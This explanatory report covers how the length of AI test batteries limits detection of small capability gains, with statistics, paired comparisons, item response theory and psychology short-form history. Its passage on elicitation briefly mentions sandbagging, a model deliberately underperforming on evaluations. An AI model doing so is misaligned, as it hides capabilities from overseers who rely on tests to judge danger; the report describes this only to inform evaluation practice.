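# Short and Long Test Batteries for Detecting Early Gains in AI Capability

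## What are short and long test batteries, and what counts as an early gain?

Some tests of AI models are far longer than others, both in the number of questions and in the time they take. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, has roughly 14,000 questions, but *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated models' MMLU scores from 100 selected ones. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a round of mostly automated benchmarks takes its members days. Assessments that involve domain experts can take a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need a closer look.

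A test battery is a set of tests that an evaluator gives together to reach one judgement about a capability. Each scored unit is called an item, which is usually a question but sometimes an agent task, in which the model uses software tools over many steps. A screening battery is a short, cheap battery that helps a developer decide whether a model needs more testing. The full battery is the longer one that the screening battery triggers or replaces. How much a short battery misses depends on what the evaluator cut and what the evaluator wanted to detect.

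### Ways of making a battery short

The simplest way to shorten a battery is to drop items. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a study of small models on limited hardware, would have needed about 200 days to run every benchmark in full. It instead used 20 randomly chosen questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for a total of 280 out of 12,032. Random sampling makes the score noisier but doesn't change what it measures. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error (the typical gap between the sample score and the true one) is roughly √(0.25/n) for n questions, or 3 percentage points when n is 280. The paper defends its sample by citing the average error of about 2 points from *tinyBenchmarks*. That is a little generous, because the 2-point figure came from carefully selected questions rather than random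 ones. The difference hardly matters here, since the study was meant to measure running time, memory and energy use, not to produce a fine-grained ranking.

Cutting the number of attempts per item makes a battery more likely to miss abilities that a model shows only occasionally. Language models often give different answers on different runs, so an evaluator may try each item several times. If a model solves a hard task on 5% of its tries, a single try will miss that ability 95% of the time, while twenty independent tries will produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeats matter much less for an average over thousands of questions, because most of the random variation already averages out across the questions.

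Shorter tasks change what the battery measures. A model that can fix a one-line bug may not be able to manage a week-long software project, and testing it on more one-line bugs won't show whether it can. Cutting human effort can also change what the battery measures, because experts who test a model by hand can follow up a strange answer or try a complicated scenario. The Frontier Model Forum warns that quick automated tests often give only partial insight into what a model can do.

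"Cheaper" can mean several things in this field. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, recommends that evaluators report item counts, model calls, human review, calls to automated judges and elapsed time separately. One of these can fall while another rises. For example, a method that chooses each question based on the previous answer needs fewer questions, but it can take longer because the questions can no longer run in parallel.

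### Three kinds of early gain

An early gain is a capability increase that is small or that appears before the model can reliably do the whole task. The term covers three different situations.

A mid-scale gain is a rise of a few points on a test that the model already partly passes, say from 52% to 55%. Many items are within the model's reach, and it now answers some correctly that it used to get wrong. But three points is no more than the standard error of the 280-question sample described above, so noise could easily cause an evaluator with that sample to miss the rise, or to see one that never happened.

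A first-success gain occurs when a model starts to occasionally complete a task it had never completed before. One success in fifty tries raises the score by only 2 percentage points, but it may still matter a great deal, because a person who can check the results and keep trying may need only one success. Testers are more likely to detect this kind of gain if they run more attempts on the same hard items, but adding easy questions doesn't help.

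A component gain is an improvement at part of a task that the model still fails as a whole. For example, an older model might fail at the first stage of a four-stage security exercise and a newer one at the last. If only complete runs count, both models score zero, however many times the evaluator repeats the exercise. To see the difference, the evaluator has to score the stages separately or write a precursor evaluation, which tests a component skill that should appear before the capability of concern. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that some developers had begun to explore both partial credit and tests of component skills.

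One capability can pass through all of these, with the parts improving first, then a rare success, then a steady climb, but it doesn't have to. A gain that is small on the scale can still have significant consequences. The Forum's report treats a modest rise as tolerable in a model far below any level of concern, but as a reason for closer testing in a model near one.

### Four jobs for a battery

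Evaluators may use test results to estimate what a model would have scored on the full benchmark or to rank several models. They may also use them to detect a change, for instance between two versions of the same model, or to rule out a dangerous level of capability, such as enough skill in biology to help a novice make a weapon.

A battery that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. For example, a short battery that scores every model exactly five points too high gives bad estimates, but it ranks models correctly and tracks changes accurately. Ruling out a danger relies on evidence that a model failed, which is convincing only if the evaluator gave the model a fair chance to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models on for further testing, since missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary test.

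*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared nearly 100 models on MMLU-Pro and on small subsets of it. With only ten questions, the ranking of the models could match the full ranking with a Kendall's tau of about 0.74. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and 0.74 means that about 87% of all pairs of models keep their order. That share is high because many of the pairs are far apart and easy to order. For two models 2 points apart on the full benchmark, no method of choosing the ten questions got the order right more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 500 questions, many methods, including plain random sampling, ordered the close pair correctly more than 90% of the time.

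Ten questions might therefore be enough to rank models that differ widely in ability. They would be nearly useless to a developer who wants to know whether this month's version is slightly better than last month's, and anyone looking for a mid-scale gain usually needs to make this second kind of comparison.

### What a battery can get wrong

Sensitivity is the probability that a battery flags a gain of a stated size when the gain is real. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a gain when there is none. For a given battery, an evaluator can usually improve one only by worsening the other. Depression screening is a clear example of this trade-off. Levis, Sun and He (2020), in *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 alone and in combination with the PHQ-9*, checked the first two questions of a nine-question depression form against diagnostic interviews. In the studies that used semistructured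 interviews, where the interviewer has some freedom to follow up, a cutoff of 2 points out of 6 caught 91% of people with major depression and wrongly flagged 33% of those without it. A cutoff of 3 lowered the false-alarm rate to 15% but caught only 72% of people with major depression.

The definition includes the words "of a stated size" because sensitivity depends on how large the effect is. In *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, the same two questions with a cutoff of 3 picked up 99% of severe cases and 73% of moderate ones, taking the full nine-question form as the standard. A battery for AI models can likewise have excellent sensitivity to a large gain and poor sensitivity to a small one. Evaluators often fix the probability of detection instead and ask for the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a battery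 detects with that probability. Yauney and colleagues set the probability at 80%, the usual statistical convention.

Items that are too easy or too hard can hide gains in a test battery of almost any length. A ceiling effect occurs when models already pass nearly every item they can pass, so a better model has little room to score higher. This happens often. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that models regularly solve new language model benchmarks. A floor effect occurs when models fail nearly every item, so an improvement too small to make them pass more items doesn't change the score. Adding more items of the same difficulty does little to fix either problem.

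Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing power that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. A capable model can look incapable if elicitation is weak, if it refuses to answer, or if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. To reduce refusals, some developers keep versions of their models that rarely refuse, purely for testing. Elicitation also complicates comparisons over time. If the newer model had better tools than the older one, part of the apparent gain may come from the tools. People may also find better prompts for a model months after its release.

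Validity is the degree to which a battery measures what its users think it measures. Predictive validity is narrower and more demanding. It is the degree to which the results forecast a later outcome that is measured independently. Security tests for AI often take the form of "capture the flag" puzzles, which resemble only some of what a real attacker does, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers often check the validity of benchmarks too little. Adding more questions can make a score more precise, but it doesn't fix a battery that measures the wrong thing.

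### Where short forms come from

Psychologists were shortening long tests more than a century ago. The Binet-Simon scale, an early intelligence test, could take an hour per child, which was too long for a school or court official with hundreds of cases. Doll (1917), in *A Brief Binet-Simon Scale*, kept two of the five tests for each year of age and cut the examination to between 5 and 10 minutes. Among 88 schoolchildren aged 5 to 10, mental ages on the short and full scales correlated at .98. This correlation is somewhat inflated because Doll scored both versions from the same records, so the short scale's tests counted in both scores.

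Within single mental-age groups the correlation was only about .50. Doll reasonably blamed the small groups and the narrow spread, since children whose mental ages lie within a year of one another differ little. The ten MMLU-Pro questions showed the same pattern, with near-perfect agreement across a wide range and much weaker agreement among those with similar scores. Doll also found that the short scale ranked 189 residents of an institution for people with intellectual disabilities fairly well (.90) but put their mental ages 5 to 10% too low. He had picked the tests that this group found hardest.

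Milder cuts did better. *The Accuracy of the Abbreviated Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scale* gives correlations of .93 to .98 at each age from 7 to 16 for a version that left out two tests per age. Short forms then became routine. According to *The Development of a Short Form of the Indonesian Version*, psychologists have made them for every edition of the Wechsler adult intelligence test. *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* cites a count of 164 abbreviated tests in six psychology journals over five years, and describes a personality inventory that was cut from 240 items to 60, then 44, then 10. It also reports much dispute over whether such short versions stay reliable and valid.

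The idea that tests serve different purposes is also older than AI evaluation. Hankins (2008), in *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, describes a framework by Kirshner and Guyatt that divides health questionnaires by purpose: measuring change in a patient, classifying patients against an outside standard, or telling people apart. He then shows how the choice of items can favour one quality over another, using an eight-item numeracy test that a researcher wants to halve. If the researcher keeps the four items that agree best with one another, reliability rises from .76 to .85 on a standard index, but the share of possible distinctions the test makes between people falls from 92% to 56%. If the researcher instead keeps four items chosen to spread people out, the test makes 95% of the distinctions, but reliability falls to .51.

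Medicine also uses short tests to decide who takes longer ones. Levis and colleagues estimated what would happen if only people who scored 2 or more on the two depression questions answered the full nine. The combination caught 82% of cases, against 86% for the full form alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. It would also reduce the number of people who had to complete the full form by 57%.

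## How small a gain can a battery of a given length detect?

Scores vary with the choice of items and from run to run, so a new model that scores 2 points higher than the old one may not be more capable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard statistics for testing whether a language model has improved, and several later papers have checked them against real results.

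### From standard error to minimum detectable difference

Suppose a model would pass a fraction p of all the items that could have gone into the battery. Its result on any one item, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides that variance by n, and the standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model at 60%, 100 items give a standard error of 4.9 points. Halving it takes 400 items, because n sits under the square root. When two models answer separate samples of n items each, their variances add, so the difference is noisier than either score:

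SE of the difference = √([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/n)

For models at 60% and 62%, this comes to 6.9 points with 100 items each.

The usual test flags any difference larger than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference will fall below that threshold half the time. To detect a true difference 80% of the time, it must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors.

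In the 60% versus 62% example, the smallest detectable gain is about 19 points with 100 items per model, 6 points with 1,000 and 2 points with 10,000. By the same formula, detecting the actual 2-point gain requires about 9,300 items per model (2.8² × 0.4756/0.02²).

A battery far shorter than that would usually miss the gain, and any difference it did flag could be misleading. With 100 items per model, the test would flag this 2-point gain about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would flag a difference between two equally good models. Any flag would need a measured gap of at least 13.5 points, nearly seven times the true one, and about one flag in five would favour the weaker model. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warned language researchers about both errors, exaggerating a difference and getting its direction wrong. It examined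 GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests then in wide use. One of these tests, MRPC, had 1,725 items and a minimum detectable difference of about 1.6 points, while papers claiming progress on it reported an average gain of 0.6 points.

Larger benchmarks have not removed the problem, because the best models now have similar scores. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared neighbouring models in the top ten of a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Even with all 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps were smaller than the benchmark could detect with 80% probability. Making many comparisons makes small gains even harder to detect. A developer who runs 40 separate tests should expect two false alarms even if nothing has changed, and the simplest correction for this roughly doubles the number of items each comparison needs.

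Some published figures for short benchmarks look much better than these because they are based on an easier standard. Yauney and colleagues, for example, require only that the better model come out ahead 80% of the time, with no limit on false alarms. On a random sample of items, meeting that standard takes a true gap of about 0.84 standard errors instead of 2.8.

### Giving both models the same items

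When two models answer separate samples, one of them may simply get easier questions. Giving both the same items removes that source of luck. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across items, the variance of the difference per item falls to

p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

If ρ is 0.5, the variance in the example halves, and detecting the 2-point gain takes about 4,700 items instead of 9,300. The number of model calls also halves, from about 18,600 to 9,300.

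| Items per model | Minimum detectable difference, separate items | Chance of flagging the 2-point gain | Minimum detectable difference, same items (ρ = 0.5) | Chance of flagging the 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 6% | 14 points | 7% |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 15% | 4 points | 25% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 83% | 1.4 points | 98% |

Counting the items on which the two models disagree shows the same thing. Items that both models pass or both fail don't show which is better. On 1,000 shared items in the example, the newer model would pass about 129 that the older one fails, and fail about 109 that the older one passes. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results, checks whether such a split is more lopsided than coin tosses would produce, and in this example it usually isn't.

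A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Kotawala made 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks and found that the unpaired calculation needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, which corresponds to a correlation slightly above 0.5. The correlation can be much higher between closely related models. At 0.9, about 930 items would be enough to detect the 2-point gain, so a battery may detect much smaller gains between two versions of one model than the headline error bars suggest.

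The evaluator needs to keep the item-by-item results, because the correlation can't be calculated from two overall scores. Several common planning calculators give the number of items per model for an unpaired test, and multiplying that number by (1 − ρ) gives only half the items a paired test needs. For models at 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, Kotawala got 515 this way when the right answer was 1,028.

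### Why related items count for less

All these formulas assume independent items. Many benchmarks violate this assumption, for example by including several questions about one passage or several versions of one maths problem with different numbers. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of the questions, so the later ones add less information than the first.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is now the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the item count by the design effect gives the number of independent items the battery is equivalent to. When ρ = 1, each group counts as a single item.

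*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well this works on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school maths problems from templates. The within-template correlation was about 0.74, so a hundred problems made from ten templates have a design effect of 7.7 and give a score about as precise as 13 independent problems would. When Qiu repeatedly drew batteries of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points if every problem had its own template and 9.2 points if the problems came from only ten. An ordinary 95% confidence interval on the ten-template battery contained the right value only about half the time.

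The loss can be much smaller, as in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems from 12 code repositories, because results within a repository correlate only weakly, at about 0.03 to 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 tasks chosen at random. An evaluator can estimate the correlation from earlier models' public results, and in Qiu's data three previous submissions were nearly as good as ten. Estimating it from the new battery alone works badly when there are few groups. With tasks from two repositories, intervals based on the battery's own variation between repositories contained the right value 53% of the time.

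Clustering affects a comparison between models only if the *difference* between their scores clusters. Two models ranked fourth and fifth on Kotawala's MMLU-Pro list were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and correcting for clustering by subject raised the required number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. That correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set, which makes sense for a claim about academic knowledge in general but is too strict for a claim about these 14 subjects. Qiu found on another maths benchmark that most of the apparent clustering problem disappeared once every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels.

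### New items or repeated attempts?

An evaluator with a fixed budget can buy new items or run the existing ones again. The choice depends on where the variance comes from. Let x be a model's chance of passing a given item. The variance of a single result splits into B, the variance of x between items, and W, the average within-item variance x(1 − x). With K attempts per item, the squared standard error of the score is

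(B + W/K)/n

Adding new items shrinks both parts, while repeating attempts on the same items shrinks only W. If new items cost nothing beyond the model calls, the best use of the budget is always one attempt on each of many items. Repeats become worthwhile when the evaluator runs out of items, or when good items are expensive to write and check.

Repeating the same items often does little to make a single model's score more precise. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeats had little within-item variance to average out. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. *Hidden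 Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly reports that items accounted for about 80% of the variance, and that running every item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used the same number of calls to add new items first and then different prompt wordings.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the noise from repeated attempts was typically larger than the noise from the choice of items, so averaging over attempts helped a lot. The results differ mainly because Wang compared models on the same items. Pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty, since an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, but it doesn't cancel the luck in each attempt, which is independent between models.

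An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two versions of a model both score near 60%, and three quarters of each version's variance lies between items, as in Zhou's data. Making ten attempts at each of 1,000 items instead of one reduces the error of a single score by only 12%. But if the two versions' chances of passing each item correlate at 0.9, the same change reduces the minimum detectable difference between them from 3.5 points to 1.9. One attempt at each of 10,000 different items would reduce it further, to 1.1 points, but few developers have that many good items for a specialised skill.

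On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem needs a measured gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the results by problem or averaging over several attempts lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times larger than these thresholds, which is roughly 16 points with neither method and 3 to 6 with both.

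Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, explains some of the remaining disagreement. On a code-reasoning benchmark, Wang found that attempt noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most of their models. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. A model that would pass an item 60% of the time may then pass it every time, which turns attempt noise, which repeats can average out, into item noise, which they can't. Lowering the temperature may also change the score itself.

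When items do cost money, Zhou and colleagues give the most efficient number of attempts per item as

K = √((W/B) × (cost of a new item/cost of an attempt))

If a new item costs as much as ten attempts, their data imply that one or two attempts per item is best for measuring a single model's score. In the invented comparison above, W/B is more than ten times larger. If a new item there costs as much as ten runs by both models, the best number is about six runs per item by each model. The exact number matters little, because the error changes slowly around the best value.

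An evaluator shouldn't count repeated attempts at an item as extra items. Zhou and colleagues show that treating 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems of the same kind. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99 problems alone, where only the variation between attempts at the same problem counts.

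### Reliability and test length

Psychologists usually describe a test's precision by its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the people who took it. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula in 1910 for how reliability changes with length. If a test has reliability r, a version k times as long has reliability

r_k = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

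If a 100-item battery has a reliability of 0.90, shortening it to 50 items would lower its reliability to 0.82, and shortening it to ten would lower it to 0.47. Doubling the battery to 200 items would raise its reliability only to 0.95.

The formula assumes that added or removed items are interchangeable with the rest, meaning that they measure the same skill equally well and have independent errors. A short form made of hand-picked items breaks this assumption, as does a longer one padded with variants of the same question. AI researchers also apply the formula to repeated trials and to judges. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it on repeated trials to judge how consistently irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's accuracy on particular questions. On MMLU-Pro, the results from two halves of the trials correlated at 0.73 on average, which the formula (with k = 2) converts to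 about 0.84 for the full set. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to a panel of five AI judges but treats the result as an upper bound, since judges from different companies aren't really interchangeable.

A battery can be highly reliable and still miss early gains, because reliability, like the correlations for the short Binet-Simon scale, falls when the test-takers are close in ability. If models that score near 60% each answer their own sample of 1,000 items, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points. The battery's reliability is then 0.98 among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.29 among successive versions of one model, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The minimum detectable difference is a better guide for a developer who wants to catch small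 improvements.

### When the battery is very small

The 1.96 and 2.8 multipliers come from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies them for large samples, but many of the most interesting batteries are small. Agent tasks are expensive to build, so a battery of them may have fewer than a hundred items.

The formula for the standard error fails most clearly when a model passes every task. At 20 out of 20, it gives zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. At 19 out of 20, the interval extends to about 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small batteries and found that even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also did badly in small samples, because resampling 20 passes can only produce 20 passes.

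Better methods are just as easy to run. The Wilson interval, which doesn't plug the observed pass rate into the standard error, gives 84% to 100% for 20 passes out of 20. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and gives 83% to 100%, though it tends to be wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all pass rates are equally likely gives almost the same answer as Wilson. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single model. The same methods also work when a model fails every task, which matters most for dangerous capabilities.

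For comparisons, Fisher's exact test works on separate samples but is conservative, so it misses more real gains. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods here, including a version for paired results. An exact version of McNemar's test also handles paired results. If the new model passes five tasks that the old one failed and fails none that the old one passed, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. Getting below 5% takes six such tasks, so on a 20-task battery with one attempt per task, the smallest gain this test can flag is 30 points. By around 500 items, the choice of method matters much less. In Kotawala's simulations at that size, five common paired tests all had false-alarm rates within about 1 point of the intended 5%.

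### A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed

Suppose a developer runs 100 separate items on each of two models, gets 60% and 62%, and reports no significant improvement. The report is accurate, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11.5 to +15.5 points, so the data are compatible with either a large gain or a large loss. If the true gain is 2 points, a battery of this size would fail to detect it 94% of the time. Kotawala similarly argues that the leaderboard gaps too small for MMLU-Pro to detect reliably don't show that the models are equal.

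A result that only just reaches significance is weak evidence of a gain. A measured gap of 1.96 standard errors is 70% of the minimum detectable difference. If the true gap is the same size as the measured one, a second battery of the same length would find a significant gap about half the time. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, a 0.46-point gap on 10,042 items was significant by the usual form of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not by the exact form (p = 0.054).

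To claim that a model has not improved by more than a certain amount, the developer has to choose that amount beforehand and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. This takes about as many items as detecting a gain of the same size. If two models both have a true score of 60%, the developer needs about 9,400 separate items per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point improvement. If the models' observed scores are equal on a battery with 100 separate items per model, the developer can rule out only improvements larger than about 14 points.

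## Can a few well-chosen questions replace a full benchmark?

The calculations so far mostly treated questions as interchangeable, but some separate models much better than others. A question that every model gets right adds nothing to a comparison, and two questions that the same models always pass or fail together add little more than one of them would. An evaluator who has earlier models' results on the full benchmark can use them to keep only the questions that seem to add information. Of the 119 papers that Ling and colleagues surveyed, 51 shorten a single benchmark by fixing the subset of questions in advance. Ten of these use only the questions themselves or a sampling rule, 15 use an easily obtained signal from the new model, such as its confidence, and the other 26 use the answers of earlier models.

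### Sampling and clustering

Random sampling needs no earlier results. Its estimate is noisy but not biased for or against any model, however unusual.

Stratified sampling makes a score depend less on which questions happen to be drawn. The evaluator divides the benchmark into groups, by subject or by how hard earlier models found the questions, and draws from each group in proportion to its size. Suppose a model passes 90% of the questions in the easy half of a benchmark and 30% in the hard half. A simple random sample of 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9 points, partly because it may contain too many easy questions. Drawing exactly 50 from each half lowers the standard error to 3.9 points. The benefit disappears if the model does equally well in every group.

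*Anchor Points* (2023) introduced a way to pick individual questions. The method starts from source models, earlier models that have already answered the whole benchmark. For each pair of questions, it measures how closely the source models' confidence in the right answer to one correlates with their confidence in the right answer to the other. A clustering algorithm then sorts the questions into groups, one for each question the evaluator can run, and picks the most central question in each group. The new model answers only these questions, and each answer is weighted by the size of its group. If a group holds 300 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions, its central question makes up 3% of the estimated score.

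All this works only if the new model behaves like the source models. The same paper describes a cruder technique that depends even more on that similarity. The technique compares the new model with each source model on a few random questions, finds the closest match, and predicts that the new model will do the same as its match on every other question. Ten questions were nearly enough to find the best match, and the predictions were competitive with those from the anchor questions.

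### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from the design of human exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Poor separation among the top models on ordinary leaderboards is one of the problems that led Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, to apply it to language models. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

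P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Discrimination controls how steeply that chance rises as ability increases. A fitting program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best explain a table of passes and failures by earlier models. For multiple-choice benchmarks, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) adds a guessing parameter to a simpler model without discrimination, because even a very weak model will sometimes pick the right option.

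The information that a question gives about a model's ability is

a²P(1 − P)

with the same a and P. It is largest when the model has an even chance of passing, and it grows with the square of the discrimination. Take a model with θ = 0 and a question with a = 2. If the question's difficulty is also 0, P is 50% and the information is 1. If the difficulty is −2, the model passes 98% of the time and the information falls to 0.07, so one well-matched question is worth about 14 easy ones.

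The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred of the well-matched questions would give a standard error of 0.1, and a hundred of the easy ones 0.38. Adding up the information assumes that, at a given ability, passing one question doesn't change the chance of passing another. *Enough is enough*, a LessWrong post that fits IRT to a maths benchmark, notes that real benchmarks break this assumption, and it reduces the total to compensate. Without a correction of this kind, the formula overstates a subset's precision.

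*tinyBenchmarks* uses IRT mainly to group questions. It clusters questions with similar fitted parameters and keeps the one nearest the centre of each cluster. After the new model has answered those, the method estimates its ability and calculates its chance of passing each question it wasn't given. The predicted score combines these chances with a weighted average of the actual answers. Metabench (2025) instead divides the range of the source models' abilities into bins, picks the most informative question for each bin, and fits a curve that converts the answers into a score, according to *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026). Metabench needs many source models to work well.

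Converting ability back to a score matters because ability and accuracy are different quantities. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different IRT abilities if they miss questions with different discrimination. A developer who tracks θ across versions could see a gain where the benchmark score shows none, or the reverse.

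### How short subsets compare with random ones

In 2024, Polo and colleagues concluded that 100 chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's MMLU score accurately. Later work reported even larger reductions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and predicted performance from 1 to 3% of the questions. Ramprasath, in *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, chose the 28 most informative questions from a set of 565 MMLU questions and ranked 91 models by their accuracy on them. This ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from the full set, compared with 0.78 for random subsets of the same size.

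Ramprasath's figures are probably too optimistic, since they come from testing the questions on the same models used to choose them. The savings also varied a lot between benchmarks. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, needed half its items to reach a correlation of 0.95. Even half wasn't enough for BBQ, which tests for several kinds of social bias. The BBQ items had low discrimination and didn't seem to measure any single ability. Ling and colleagues also conclude that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark.

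Yauney and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using different models to choose the questions and to test them. They used public leaderboard results for up to 470 models from four benchmarks, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In each of 50 trials, they selected questions using 300 randomly chosen source models, then tried the subset on 50 other models. For every pair of those 50, they checked whether the model with the higher full-benchmark score also scored higher on the subset. Their main measure, which this report calls the ranking threshold, is the smallest gap in full-benchmark scores at which the subset ranks pairs correctly at least 80% of the time.

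With ten questions, no method had a ranking threshold below 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Anchor Points did best at this size, and the others were often much worse. On MMLU, the threshold was 12.5 points for *tinyBenchmarks* and 20 for random sampling.

The advantage of choosing questions over sampling them at random shrank as the subsets grew. On MMLU-Pro, 50 questions gave thresholds of about 4 points for Anchor Points, 5 for *tinyBenchmarks* and 6.6 for random sampling. With 100 questions, the threshold was 3.7 points for both selection methods and 4.4 for random sampling. Random sampling did as well as the selection methods at around 250 questions on the three larger benchmarks and 200 on GPQA. At those sizes, every threshold was 2 points or less.

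Anchor Points was the worst method with 1,000 questions. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its groups had become too uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the 1,000 groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth held half the benchmark, so a few answers had to represent many questions. Using more source models helped modestly, but less than adding even a few more questions.

Choosing questions carefully therefore helps most when the evaluator can run only a few dozen, as might happen with agent tasks that take hours each. But these experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and running 250 of those instead of 25 would often add little time or expense.

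### What a high rank correlation hides

As the ten-question rankings on MMLU-Pro showed, pairs of models that are easy to order can raise a rank correlation. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs are far apart, and a subset of questions orders all of them correctly but does no better than a coin toss on the other 20. It will get about 90 pairs right, which gives a respectable Kendall's tau of about 0.8 even though the subset is useless for close comparisons.

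Yauney and colleagues found this problem among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, all trained to follow instructions. Most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every selection method had a ranking threshold of at least 5 points, so the 51% of pairs that were no more than 5 points apart could not be ranked reliably. With 1,000 questions, most methods had a threshold of 2 points, which still left 21% of pairs in doubt. A model that leads by a wide margin is easier to place. Two thirds of the top model's comparisons exceeded the 25-question threshold, compared with one third for a model in the middle.

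A low correlation can also mislead. Ten questions chosen by Anchor Points had a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, but the ranking threshold was about 6 points on both. Tau was lower on GPQA because the models' scores were closer together (21 to 45%, compared with 25 to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard), so fewer pairs of models were easy to rank.

High reliability figures need the same caution. Gignac and Ilić (2025), in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, built tests of 58 to 60 questions with reliabilities of .959 to .989, comparable to those of good intelligence tests. Those values apply to a varied group of models. If successive versions of one model differed only a tenth as much, the same tests would have a reliability of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 among those versions.

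The ranking threshold is a lenient standard for detecting a gain. It requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors, against 2.8 for the significance test described earlier, and meeting the stricter standard for the same gap takes about 11 times as many questions. A random subset of 250 questions with a ranking threshold of 2 points would have to grow to nearly 2,800 before a significance test could detect a 2-point gap 80% of the time. The lenient standard may be enough for a developer who wants to keep the better of two versions, because picking the wrong one of two nearly equal models does little harm, but it is usually not enough for a developer who needs to know whether a dangerous skill has increased.

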